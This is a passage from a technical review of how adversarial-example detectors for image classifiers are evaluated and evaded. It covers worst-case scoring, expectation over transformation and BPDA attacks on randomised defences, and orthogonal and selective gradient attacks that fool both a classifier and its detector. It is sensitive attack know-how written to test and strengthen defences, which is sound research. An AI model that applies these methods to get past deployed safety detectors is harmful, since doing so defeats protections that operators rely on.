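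NSS had an even steeper fall, but this result calls for more caution. It scored 96.0 at a budget of 0.0625 and 97.3 at 0.25, but only 9.4 at 0.125, where the group also includes Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* reports the same 9.4. Judging by MEAD's counts of successful attacks, however, Square Attack fooled the classifier on only about a third of the images. Even if NSS missed every one of these, its AUC should have stayed above 60, given its scores at the neighbouring budgets, so something else about the test probably contributed to the low score.

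### Is the worst case a fair standard?

Whether the worst-case rate is a fair measure depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who picks one of the seven attacks at random and submits one image faces the pooled detection rate. An attacker who has learned from published results which attack usually works best faces the lowest single-attack rate. An attacker who can find out, for each image, which version will get past the detector faces the worst-case rate.

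MEAD's attacker does not know the detector, so in practice they would have to submit the versions one by one, and the detector would flag each failed attempt. In the example with independent misses, the attacker succeeds for 52% of images if the service ignores failed attempts and allows all seven tries. If the service blocks an account after the first flagged image, the attacker gets only one try, with a 10% chance of success. The worst-case score assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is reasonable for an anonymous website but less so for a system with identified users.

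An attacker with a private copy of the detector can test all the versions in advance and submit only one that passes. But this attacker could also attack the detector directly and would not be limited to standard methods, so MEAD is too lenient a test in that case. Granese and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and leave attackers with full knowledge to future work.

A worst-case score can fall when a tester adds attacks, even if none is better than those already in the group. Granese and colleagues partly attribute the low $L_\infty$ scores to this, because those groups contain three or more methods while the $L_1$ groups contain only one. So a low score in a large group does not prove that attacks under that norm are harder to defend against, and scores from different lists of attacks aren't comparable.

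In other respects, MEAD is milder than its name for the attack suggests. The attacker can't choose freely between norms or budgets, because each group fixes both. The overall score is the equally weighted average of four groups: $L_1$, $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and a single attack that rotates and shifts the image. For KD-BU, the four scores are 50.9, 59.0, 36.8 and 65.4, which average 53.0. Without the rotation group, where the detector has only one attack to catch, the average would be 48.9. Some of the budgets are also unrealistically large, such as an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which would let an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey.

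On balance, the worst-case count is the better guide to security, because it exposes a weakness like MagNet's against C&W. A pooled score is more narrowly useful for testing whether one configuration works against several attacks that occur in known proportions. Both scores are much easier to interpret alongside the single-attack results, which show whether a low worst case comes from one very effective attack or from many small, scattered failures.

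### Recent evaluations

Neither score seems to have become standard. After the 2023 minimax response to MEAD, *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) again tested detectors on simultaneous attacks. In one comparison, a detector trained on Gini attacks detected none of the PGD images made with the Fisher-Rao loss.

More recent papers often mix attacks in training instead. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on several families of attack and tests it on each family separately, which shows whether a single detector can learn many attacks. The paper avoids calling the detector "attack-agnostic" because its training set includes examples of every attack. *FeatureLens* (2025) combines FGSM, PGD, C&W and a ready-made set of adversarial images called DAmageNet into one training set.

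In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) use the label "Combine" for a training set that mixes FGSM, PGD and JSMA images. The label is easy to confuse with the combination attack of Sheikholeslami and colleagues. Pu and colleagues' detector adds slight random noise to an image and measures how much the neurons' outputs change, on the theory that adversarial images are less stable than clean ones. They wanted to train on the most stable adversarial images they could make, expecting that a detector that recognised these would also recognise less stable ones. That assumption might fail for an attack that leaves a different trace, as the Gini and cross-entropy attacks did in the artificial dataset.

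*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests uncertainty in a group of images instead of one image at a time. Its detector compares a batch of incoming images with a set of known clean ones. It measures how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch, and how much each image's features vary when random noise is added. A permutation test repeatedly reshuffles the two sets to find what differences arise by chance, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of clean batches.

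The main results are for FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, each tested separately. AutoAttack combines four attacks, but it targets the classifier rather than the detector. With PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged essentially every batch of ten adversarial images, while an earlier batch detector flagged 29%. Detection is harder when a batch also contains clean images. In batches of 50, the detection rate fell from 90% when 60% of the images were clean to 35% when 80% were clean.

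This kind of detector gives one answer for a whole batch, so neither the pooled nor the worst-case score applies to it directly. An attacker could also mix several attacks within a batch. Zhou and colleagues note that adversarial images can be either more or less spread out than clean ones, so a mixture might bring the overall spread closer to that of clean images. Their main tests used one attack per batch, so they do not rule this out.

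## Attacking through the detector's randomness

The standard attacks in pooled and worst-case tests do not account for the detector's random draws. An attacker who knows about the draws can account for them, mainly through expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Why a single draw misleads the attacker

Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random set of units on each forward pass, so the gradient that an attack such as PGD follows depends on which units are off. The attacker computes the gradient with one set switched off, but the detector will run the image through the network with 30 or 50 other sets switched off.

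Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40%. The attacker should brighten the pixel, but with one draw per step will darken it 40% of the time. With 11 draws per step, the average gradient has the wrong sign about 25% of the time, and with 101 draws about 2%. Errors partly cancel over many steps, but every wrong move uses up a step.

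Reusing the same few draws at every step gives a steadier gradient, but the attack then fits those draws and may fail on others. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in the tests of a defence by Xie and colleagues, which randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros at a random position. Xie and colleagues attacked a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and this left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible".

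There are only about 12,500 patterns, and an attacker doesn't have to try them all. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and averaged the gradients. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

### Averaging over draws

EOT began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world, where the angle and the lighting change from one photograph to the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Leaving aside the limit on the size of the change, the attack solves

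$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, and $y_t$ is the label that the attacker wants. For the turtle, t sets the viewpoint and the lighting. For a dropout detector, t is the choice of units to switch off. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling:

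1. Draw k random versions of the defence.
2. Compute the gradient for each version and average the k gradients.
3. Move the image one step in the direction of the average, and start again with new draws.

Using ten draws per step takes about ten times as much computation as using one. The attack also tends to need a larger change to the image, because the same change has to work on every draw. In the 2017 experiments, a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change.

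### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

An attacker can average the predictions and then compute the loss, or compute the loss for each draw and then average the losses. If $p_j$ is the probability of the true class on draw j, the two quantities are

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \big(-\log p_j\big)$$

The formulas look alike but lead to different attacks. If two draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second already has the wrong label, so the attacker should work on the first. The table shows how fast each loss rises as one draw's true-class probability falls.

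| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight in the average of the losses | 0.56 | 5 |
| Weight in the loss of the average | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the losses gives the second draw nine times the weight of the first, so the attack mostly optimizes against a draw it has already fooled. Taking the loss of the average weights both draws equally.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, drew this distinction for classifiers that add random noise to an image many times and report the most likely class. They argued that an attack using the loss of the average prediction targets the smoothed classifier itself, whereas one using the average of the losses looks for an image that fools the underlying network despite the noise. Earlier attacks on smoothed classifiers had used the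 average of the losses, with little success. Salman and colleagues got their strongest attacks by averaging the predictions first, and found little benefit from using more than 128 draws of noise.

The imbalance reverses when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Such an attack raises the logarithm of the target label's probability, which changes fastest where that probability is low. With only two classes, the target's probabilities in the example are 0.1 and 0.9, and the draw at 0.1, which the attack has not yet fooled, gets nine times the weight of the other. The original EOT attack also averages the losses, but it avoids the untargeted attack's problem because it has a target label.

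Neither loss measures whether the draws agree. True-class probabilities of 0.5 and 0 have the same mean as 0.25 and 0.25, so the loss of the average is the same for both pairs. But with two classes, the first pair's variance score is 0.125 and the second's is zero, so a detector with a threshold of 0.02 flags only the first. An attacker can add an uncertainty term to the objective, or choose a loss that stops rewarding progress on draws that already give the wrong label.

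### Steps that have no usable gradient

Some defences include a step that gives the attacker no gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Both 0.37 and 0.38 become 0.4, so a small change to the pixel doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. Averaging the gradient over random draws can't help, because it is zero on every draw.

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced, gets around such a step. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, rounding included, but replaces the rounding with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the simplest replacement is the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. The attacker uses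 the replacement only for the gradient, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

Attackers combine BPDA with EOT when a step is both random and non-differentiable, as in image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. BPDA supplies a gradient for each random draw, and EOT averages these gradients. Athalye and colleagues attacked quilting this way, along with a defence that drops random pixels and fills them back in. Their attacks reduced accuracy to zero on the strongest defence in that group.

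An attack needs only EOT, not BPDA, to handle ordinary dropout. Once the random choice of units is fixed, switching a unit off multiplies its output by zero, and the rest of the network has a gradient as usual.

### The 2017 attack on the dropout detector

Carlini and Wagner tested the uncertainty signal of Feinman and colleagues by itself, with 30 passes per image. On MNIST, with the variance threshold at 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. When the C&W attack was run with no knowledge of the detector, the detector caught 75% of its images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It probably caught most of them because the attack tends to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where the passes disagree.

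Carlini and Wagner then tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. They merged them into a single function with one extra class, which stands for "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (1+U(x)-\tau)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{for the extra class}\end{cases}$$

Z is again the network's raw outputs, U the variance score and τ the threshold. Suppose the largest raw output is 10 and τ is 0.02. If an image's variance score is 0.05, the extra class gets 10.3 and G chooses it. If the variance score is 0.01, the extra class gets 9.9 and G chooses the ordinary class. So if the C&W attack can make G choose the target label, the image has the wrong label and passes the detector.

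A similar merged function had worked every time against a detector built from a second neural network, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images made this way. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the variance score, which the detector computes from probabilities instead of raw outputs. Probabilities respond very unevenly to changes in the raw outputs. With two classes, if one class's lead in raw output grows from 0 to 1, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the lead grows from 9 to 10, the probability rises by less than 0.0001, about 3,000 times less. No single value of the C&W attack's balancing constant, c, works in both cases.

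Their second attempt left the variance score out of the objective altogether. They sampled K versions of the network, each with its own fixed choice of dropped units, and added up the ordinary C&W loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If all K versions give the target label, and K is large enough, a new random version will very probably give it too. Because of the lower limit of −κ, a version stops contributing to the gradient once the target leads by κ in it, so the search concentrates on the remaining versions. Agreement on the label doesn't guarantee a low variance. With two classes, two passes that assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 to the target agree on the label but have a variance of 0.08, four times the threshold. In practice, agreement was enough, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

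The attack required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average $L_2$ distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest increase among the defences they tested, although they also report a distance of 3.81 for the density signal, which they broke separately with a two-phase attack. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.1 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers would change each by about 5/255, less than the usual limit of 8/255. This comparison is rough because C&W doesn't spread its changes evenly.

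The C&W attack sets no fixed limit on how much it changes an image, so its 98% success rate means that evasive images exist fairly close to nearly every original, but not necessarily within any particular distance. The detector would have been a serious obstacle to an attacker who could change a CIFAR-10 image only as much as was needed to fool the undefended network.

### Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

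Carlini and Wagner also tested limited-knowledge attackers. On MNIST, 90% of the attacks made on a substitute model also worked on the real one. A further 15% increase in distortion, to 4.23, raised that share to 98%.

Attacking a randomized network is like attacking an unseen one, because in both cases the image has to fool networks the attacker couldn't examine while making it. This also helps explain the increase on CIFAR-10, where images that transfer between ordinary networks already need about four times the usual distortion. Dropout therefore forces a fully informed attacker to use nearly as much distortion as one without access to the model.

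For this reason, Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they tested that was "not completely broken", and in 2017 they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They suggested that a randomised detector might succeed if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks. However, they attacked the uncertainty and density signals separately, so they reported no success rate against the detector that combines the two.

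### Stochastic activation pruning

Much of the later evidence on random draws comes from randomised classifiers, which use randomness to keep labels correct under attack rather than to detect attacks. Researchers score them by accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that still get the right label, which is different from a detection rate. If six out of ten passes give the wrong label, a classifier that takes a majority vote has failed, but an uncertainty-based detector would probably flag the image because the passes disagree. The results therefore show whether an attacker can optimise through the randomness, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the attacker would also get past a detector.

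The stochastic activation pruning (SAP) detector in the pooled test of Sheikholeslami and colleagues began as such a classifier. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) designed SAP for already trained networks, with a rule that keeps units with large outputs more often. Ordinary dropout gave their CIFAR-10 classifier little protection, and they suspected that training with dropout teaches the thinned-out networks to behave alike. If they are right, this would also be a problem for a dropout detector, because it depends on the passes behaving differently under attack.

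Athalye and colleagues broke SAP by averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step of an iterative attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a budget of 0.015 and to zero with 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs, accuracy was still below 10% at the larger budget. This stricter count is closer to what an attacker needs against a detector, but the ten wrong answers could still be different labels, or the same label with very different probabilities.

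Athalye and colleagues criticise the original evaluation for taking only a single gradient step. That isn't entirely fair, since Dhillon and colleagues averaged their gradients over draws and also ran one iterative attack. The later attack probably did better because it was more thorough and fixed a numerical fault. SAP divides each unit it keeps by the probability of keeping it, and the gradients had exploded when that probability was very close to zero.

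### Barrage of Random Transforms

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, drawn from a pool of 30 that includes crops, blurs, added noise and JPEG compression. They tested it against EOT and BPDA, using a small neural network to imitate each transformation in the backward pass, and reported that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training.

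Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the imitation networks had made the attack too weak. They rebuilt BaRT because the original code and models were not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the attacks in the table use EOT with 40 steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. They differ only in how they get a gradient through the transformations.

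| Gradient | Accuracy, nearly full set of transformations | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where one exists, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than pretending the transformations weren't there. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on those fewer than 11 pixels away in the input, but a crop can move part of a 224-by-224 image much farther. The networks had also learned from unaltered images, whereas BaRT applies its transformations in sequence, so most of them receive an already altered image. One bad approximation can also spoil the gradient, since it passes through the whole chain.

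An attack that uses both EOT and BPDA can still make a defence look much more robust than it is. On the nearly full version, the apparent accuracy fell by half when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own defence from differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as possible. It is related to BaRT but isn't the same system. On Imagenette, it was 89.0% accurate without an attack and 70.8% accurate under standard EOT. A stronger attack reduced this to 6.3%. The new attack combined three changes:

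- Its loss was the highest average raw output of any wrong class minus that of the true class.
- It gave less weight to gradients that pass through certain branches of the network, a method known to help attacks transfer.
- It used an optimiser called AggMo, which combines several running averages of past gradients.

The optimiser mattered most. AggMo alone brought accuracy down to 23%, while the other two changes without momentum left it at 51%. Momentum carries information from one step to the next, so the attack in effect averages over many more draws than it makes at any single step. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvements to lower variance in the gradient. Attacks tended to be stronger when the gradient varied less from draw to draw.

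BaRT-style defences shuffle the order of their transformations, and the standard EOT attack used a different order for every draw. Using one order for all the draws within a step also lowered accuracy under EOT, from 70.8% to 51.4%. All the new attacks did this and the baseline didn't, so comparing them directly overstates how much the new loss contributed.

AutoAttack did badly against the same defence, leaving 85.5% accuracy even with EOT added. It stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier mislabels it. That makes sense for a fixed network, but a random one may mislabel the image on one draw and label it correctly on the next.

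Some versions of BaRT have kept more of their accuracy under attack. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, kept the non-differentiable transformations and attacked with momentum and EOT on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.031, accuracy was 3.4% when BaRT applied one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. The last figure may overstate the defence's robustness, because their formula takes the gradient with respect to the transformed image. This amounts to treating every transformation as the identity, which was clearly weaker than using exact gradients in the Imagenette test. Sitawarin and colleagues' own defence also kept 29.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their best attack, although ordinary adversarial training did better, at 45% to 47%.

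### Tests from 2025 and 2026

EOT is now a routine part of testing randomised defences, but recent results suggest that researchers often use too few draws. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised defence's accuracy by about 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255, and by about 19 at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, so even 20 may not have been enough.

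By that standard, the evaluation in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is fairly light. Its PGD test of a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier uses five draws per step. Accuracy falls steadily under longer attacks, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradients are informative, but it warns that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further.

That caution is sensible, because normal-looking gradients don't prove that a defence is sound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, or a larger perturbation budget that doesn't help the attacker. Other researchers began to take the absence of these signs to mean that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence that adds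 random noise can show none of the five signs and still owe its apparent robustness to misleading gradients.

Results on diffusion models raise the harder question of whether EOT can remove the effect of randomness at all. DiffPure, a 2022 defence, adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount how its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from 70.6% in the original paper to about 46% when other researchers used stronger attacks, including EOT with full gradients. It dropped to 16.8% when another group removed the randomness from the test.

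In their experiments, Yuezhang and Wei found that the model's random noise affected the purified image about 170 times as much as the changes they made to the input. They conclude that averaging doesn't recover the best direction of attack when the draws differ this much.

The 16.8% figure assumes an attacker who knows which random numbers the defence will draw, whereas the usual attacker knows only how the defence works. The figure would be realistic for a system that always uses the same random numbers. Similarly, a dropout detector that switches off the same units for every image uses a fixed set of networks, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could optimise against exactly those networks.

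*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) also tests DiffPure, in a comparison of many defences under BPDA and EOT on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. DiffPure keeps 81.4% accuracy there, far more than the 46% that Yuezhang and Wei cite. The evaluations may differ in other ways, but the BaRT results would also predict higher accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients. The paper's own defence scores 87.1% in the same comparison, which still needs to be confirmed with an attack that uses exact gradients.

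Averaging also helps attackers who can't compute gradients. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the attacker sees only the classifier's output scores and repeats each query up to ten times to average out the randomness. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and about 70% against two others. It did worse against the paper's own method, which multiplies the raw outputs by a random factor. A limit on queries would make this averaging harder, since ten repeats per step use up the allowance ten times as fast.

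Few of these recent tests measure detection. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) does, but its detector looks for defects in photographs of manufactured objects, not for adversarial changes. On the MVTec-AD dataset, the detector's AUC was 97.7 on untouched images, 76.2 under ordinary PGD and 67.1 under PGD with EOT and BPDA. On a second dataset, VisA, the combined attack was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD. An evaluation should therefore include ordinary PGD as well, even when the defence is randomised.

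## Seeking a wrong label and low uncertainty together

Averaging over random draws gives the attacker a usable gradient, but the attacker still has to choose what to average. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past the dropout detector by averaging the classification loss alone and leaving the variance score out. The more obvious approach is to put both goals into one objective:

$$\min_{x'} \; L(x',t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

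Here x′ is the altered image, which must stay within the perturbation budget. L is the classification loss for the attacker's chosen label t, and it falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that label. The term g is the detector's score minus its threshold, or U(x′) − τ for an uncertainty-based detector, and it is negative when the image passes. The weight λ sets how large an increase in L the attacker accepts for a given decrease in g. If any wrong label will do, the attacker can replace L with the logarithm of the true label's probability.

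### Uncertainty rises before it falls

The two terms conflict at the start of an attack. A clean picture of a cat usually has low uncertainty because the classifier is confident that it is a cat. To change the label to "dog", the attack has to move the picture across the boundary between the classes, where the passes disagree most and uncertainty is therefore high.

Suppose a detector makes two passes. One adds 1 to the dog class's lead in raw output, and the other subtracts 1. The table shows a picture moving from one class to the other.

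| Dog's lead in raw output | Label | Variance | Detector with threshold 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | cat | 0.005 | passes |
| −1.5 | cat | 0.046 | flags |
| 0 | tie | 0.107 | flags |
| 1.5 | dog | 0.046 | flags |
| 3 | dog | 0.005 | passes |

The detector passes the picture at both ends and flags it everywhere near the middle. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, observed the same pattern in attacks on real networks trained on CIFAR-10: the variance grew until the label flipped, then shrank as the attack moved further into the wrong class.

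At a lead of −3, moving towards "dog" lowers the log-probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.047 and raises the variance at a rate of 0.0088. If λ is above about 5.4, the variance term outweighs the log-probability term, and the attack moves the picture further into the "cat" class. With λ at 4, the attack starts towards "dog" but gets stuck before the boundary, where the variance rises more steeply. With λ at 1, it crosses the boundary, and both terms fall from there.

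A very small weight does no harm in this example because there is only one route from cat to dog. A real image can change in thousands of directions, and some that flip the label result in much lower uncertainty than others. The weight makes the attack favour the lower-uncertainty directions, which matters most when the budget is too small to push the image far past the boundary.

### The 2019 detector-aware test

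Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried a joint-objective attack on their own detector and its rivals, using the photographs of cats and dogs. Their objective was

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \log p_y(x+\delta) + \frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big\|y^{(r)}(x+\delta)-\bar y(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the full network gives the true label, and the second term is the variance score. They attacked only images that the full network labelled correctly, with budgets of 10 and 20 brightness steps and weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. For each image they averaged the gradient over 50 draws and took a single FGSM step. (The printed formula for the step has the sign that would raise the objective. This is presumably a misprint, since the attacks did fool the classifier.)

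Adding the variance term made the attack worse at fooling the classifier against every detector. For the minimum-uncertainty detector, the attack's success rate dropped considerably as the term's weight rose, while the AUC fell only slightly. For uniform dropout and stochastic activation pruning, the success rate fell only at the higher weights, and the AUC rose a little. The faster variant of the minimum-uncertainty detector did best on both measures.

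A falling success rate for a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness. The attack computes its only gradient at the clean image, where the goals of a wrong label and low uncertainty conflict. It never uses the gradients on the far side of the boundary, where the goals agree. Based on the cat-and-dog example, we would expect the success rate to fall for any detector of this kind, good or bad.

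FGSM was also a weak attack on this classifier. At the smaller budget, ordinary FGSM lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 74.9%, while MIM, with 20 steps and the same budget, lowered it to 12.9%. The one-step method could therefore fool the network on only about a fifth of the images, even without a detector to evade. The 50 draws per step were ample, but the attack took only one step, and an iterative version of the same test would have been much more informative.

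### What goes wrong with a fixed weight

Even with more steps, the attacker still has to choose λ. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe a failure they call perturbation waste, in which an attack spends its perturbation budget on a goal it has already met while the other remains unmet. For example, it may push the detector's score far below the threshold on a picture that the classifier still labels correctly as a cat. It can also push an image deep into the wrong class while the detector still flags it easily.

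A suitable weight usually exists for a given image, but the attacker has to search for it. The same weight also has to work at every step of the attack, from the clean image to the finished adversarial example. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that in the worst case no single weight works for all of them.

An attacker can avoid the weight by stating both goals as constraints. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) looks for the smallest change that gives a confidence above 0.95 in the wrong label and an uncertainty no higher than the original image's. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a model that computes its uncertainty directly instead of sampling it. Nearly all the resulting images looked like their originals. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, dropping the uncertainty constraint changed the uncertainty by only about 1%, so an attacker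 who sought confidence alone would have done almost as well.

### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues keep the iterative search of PGD but remove the weight. At each step their attack works on one goal only. In the selective version, the image moves against the direction

$$d = \begin{cases}\nabla L & \text{if the label is not yet } t\\ \nabla g & \text{if the label is } t\end{cases}$$

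The attack changes the image until the classifier gives it the target label, and only then lowers the detector's score. With an uncertainty-based detector, this means lowering the variance. If doing so changes the label back, the next step tries to restore the target label.

The drawback is that a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other, since the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. The orthogonal version removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other one:

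$$d = \begin{cases}\nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if the label is not yet } t\\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if the label is } t\end{cases}$$

(The paper's formula swaps the two gradients inside the projections, but its text describes this version.) The remaining part of each gradient is perpendicular to the other gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the other quantity.

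For example, in a two-pixel image where ∇L is (2, 1) and ∇g is (−2, 0), brightening the first pixel raises the classification loss and lowers the detector's score, so the goals conflict there. Only changing the second pixel can lower the loss without affecting the detector's score. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1 under each rule, treating both functions as linear over that distance.

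| Rule | Change to the two pixels | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | −0.10, −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1.1 | +0.02, −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | +0.20, −0.10 | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Selective, label not yet t | −0.20, −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Selective, label is t | +0.20, 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Orthogonal, label not yet t | 0, −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
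| Orthogonal, label is t | +0.04, −0.08 | 0 | −0.08 |

With the weighted sum, both quantities fall only if λ is between 1 and 1.25. If the detector's gradient later shrinks to half its length, λ must be between 2 and 2.5, so no fixed λ works at both points.

One selective step of each kind lowers L by 0.10 in total and leaves g unchanged. One orthogonal step of each kind also lowers L by 0.10 in total, and it lowers g by 0.08. But the orthogonal attack starts much more slowly, since its first step lowers L by 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the selective attack. An attacker with a small budget may do better with the selective rule.

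### Four detectors from 2019 to 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two rules on four published detectors that no one had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier to have deliberate weak spots. Attacks tend to find these, and the detector recognises the activations they produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to spot adversarial images from the classifier's hidden activations.
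- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network that sees a transformed version of the image.
- A detector based on steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in pictures, looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. It succeeded only if the classifier gave that label and the detector let the image through. The first three columns of figures are for an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01 and a detector that flags 5% of clean images. The last is for a budget of 0.031 and a detector that flags half of all clean images.

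| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Orthogonal | Selective | Better of the two, strict detector, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% | 86.5% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not run | 62% |

At the larger budget and the usual 5% false positive rate, classifier accuracy fell to 0% and the detectors flagged none of the adversarial examples. Bryniarski and colleagues report AUCs below 50% for all four detectors, although the steganalysis detector's was almost exactly 50% because the attack could rarely lower its score below the clean image's. They had rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of the original final classifier, so the result shows that its pixel features are unreliable, but not that the published system itself fails.

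The DLA row fits the trade-off in the two-pixel example. The selective rule succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal one at the small budget. Against the honeypot defence, the two rules did equally well until the detector became strict, after which the orthogonal rule did clearly better. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying either rule blindly, since another defence may require a different way of avoiding waste.

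The honeypot defence also shows that a good score against FGSM is weak evidence of robustness. Ordinary FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector distinguished the attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 99.4%. The same detector failed almost completely against an iterative attack that took it into account.

None of the four detectors is uncertainty-based. SID is the closest, since it measures disagreement between two networks, but both networks are fixed and the attacker can compute their gradients exactly. The two rules don't depend on the kind of detector, and an attacker could estimate ∇g for a dropout detector by averaging over draws (EOT). But the estimate would be noisy, and noise in either gradient makes the projection less accurate. The 2021 results are good evidence that earlier joint-objective tests were too weak, but only indirect evidence about how dropout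 or Bayesian detectors would perform.

### Prior Networks

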